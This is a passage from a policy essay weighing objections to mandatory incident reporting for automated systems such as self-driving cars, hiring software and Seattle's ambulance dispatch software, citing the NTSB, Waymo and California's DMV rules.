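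Incident reports can explain a failure without revealing trade secrets, which is the companies' objection to detailed reporting. Waymo published the cause of its work-zone incursions in a paragraph that would hardly help a competitor, and the NTSB explained how Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg without printing the code. An investigator can see everything and publish only what others need to avoid the same mistake. Companies have a weaker case for withholding the date and place of a crash on a public street.

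Privacy is a stronger objection, since emergency calls contain medical details and a hiring log would hold the race or age of people who never got the job. Access controls and deletion dates can reduce the risk but not remove it. A requirement to keep logs would also undercut the Seattle Fire Department's argument that its software does not need surveillance review because it stores no call audio. The department would have to defend both the software and the log in public. A city could reasonably decide to keep the recordings with its existing 911 records and give the vendor no copy.

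The risk of lawsuits may make companies less candid, since a company that expects plaintiffs to read its internal reviews has a reason to write less, or to run its tests through lawyers, as Workday did. Aviation law compromises by keeping an investigator's conclusions out of court while leaving the underlying facts available. For emergency dispatch, the law should protect what a dispatcher tells an investigator in confidence, but not the log of when the prompt appeared and when the ambulance arrived, because that is the evidence injured people most need.

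Regulators can also require too much reporting. California used to require companies to report every time a car left autonomous mode during testing, including precautionary and routine interventions. The state's DMV dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*. It now asks about failures that prevent the software from driving reliably and make the test driver take over. For hiring software, much of the data already exists, so the main cost would be paying people to read it. A small employer could leave the log to its vendor, and a national board could investigate a few cases thoroughly and use the rest for statistics.

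The last objection is that a regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees. The California department accepted many of the companies' requests when it revised its rules, such as asking them to describe the evidence that their cars are safe instead of submitting all of it. This could be capture or a sensible response to informed criticism. Seven months after adopting the rules, the department barred the largest company it regulates from every freeway in the state.

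The greater danger may be that investigators depend on the company for data and for help interpreting it, as the NTSB does. The board has some protection because it is independent of the Department of Transportation and issues no permits, so it can criticise regulators as well as companies. It criticised Arizona's after the Tempe crash. Seattle's Fire Department, by contrast, chose its dispatch software, wrote the contract that stopped the tracking of some ambulances, and would be the first to review a call that went wrong.
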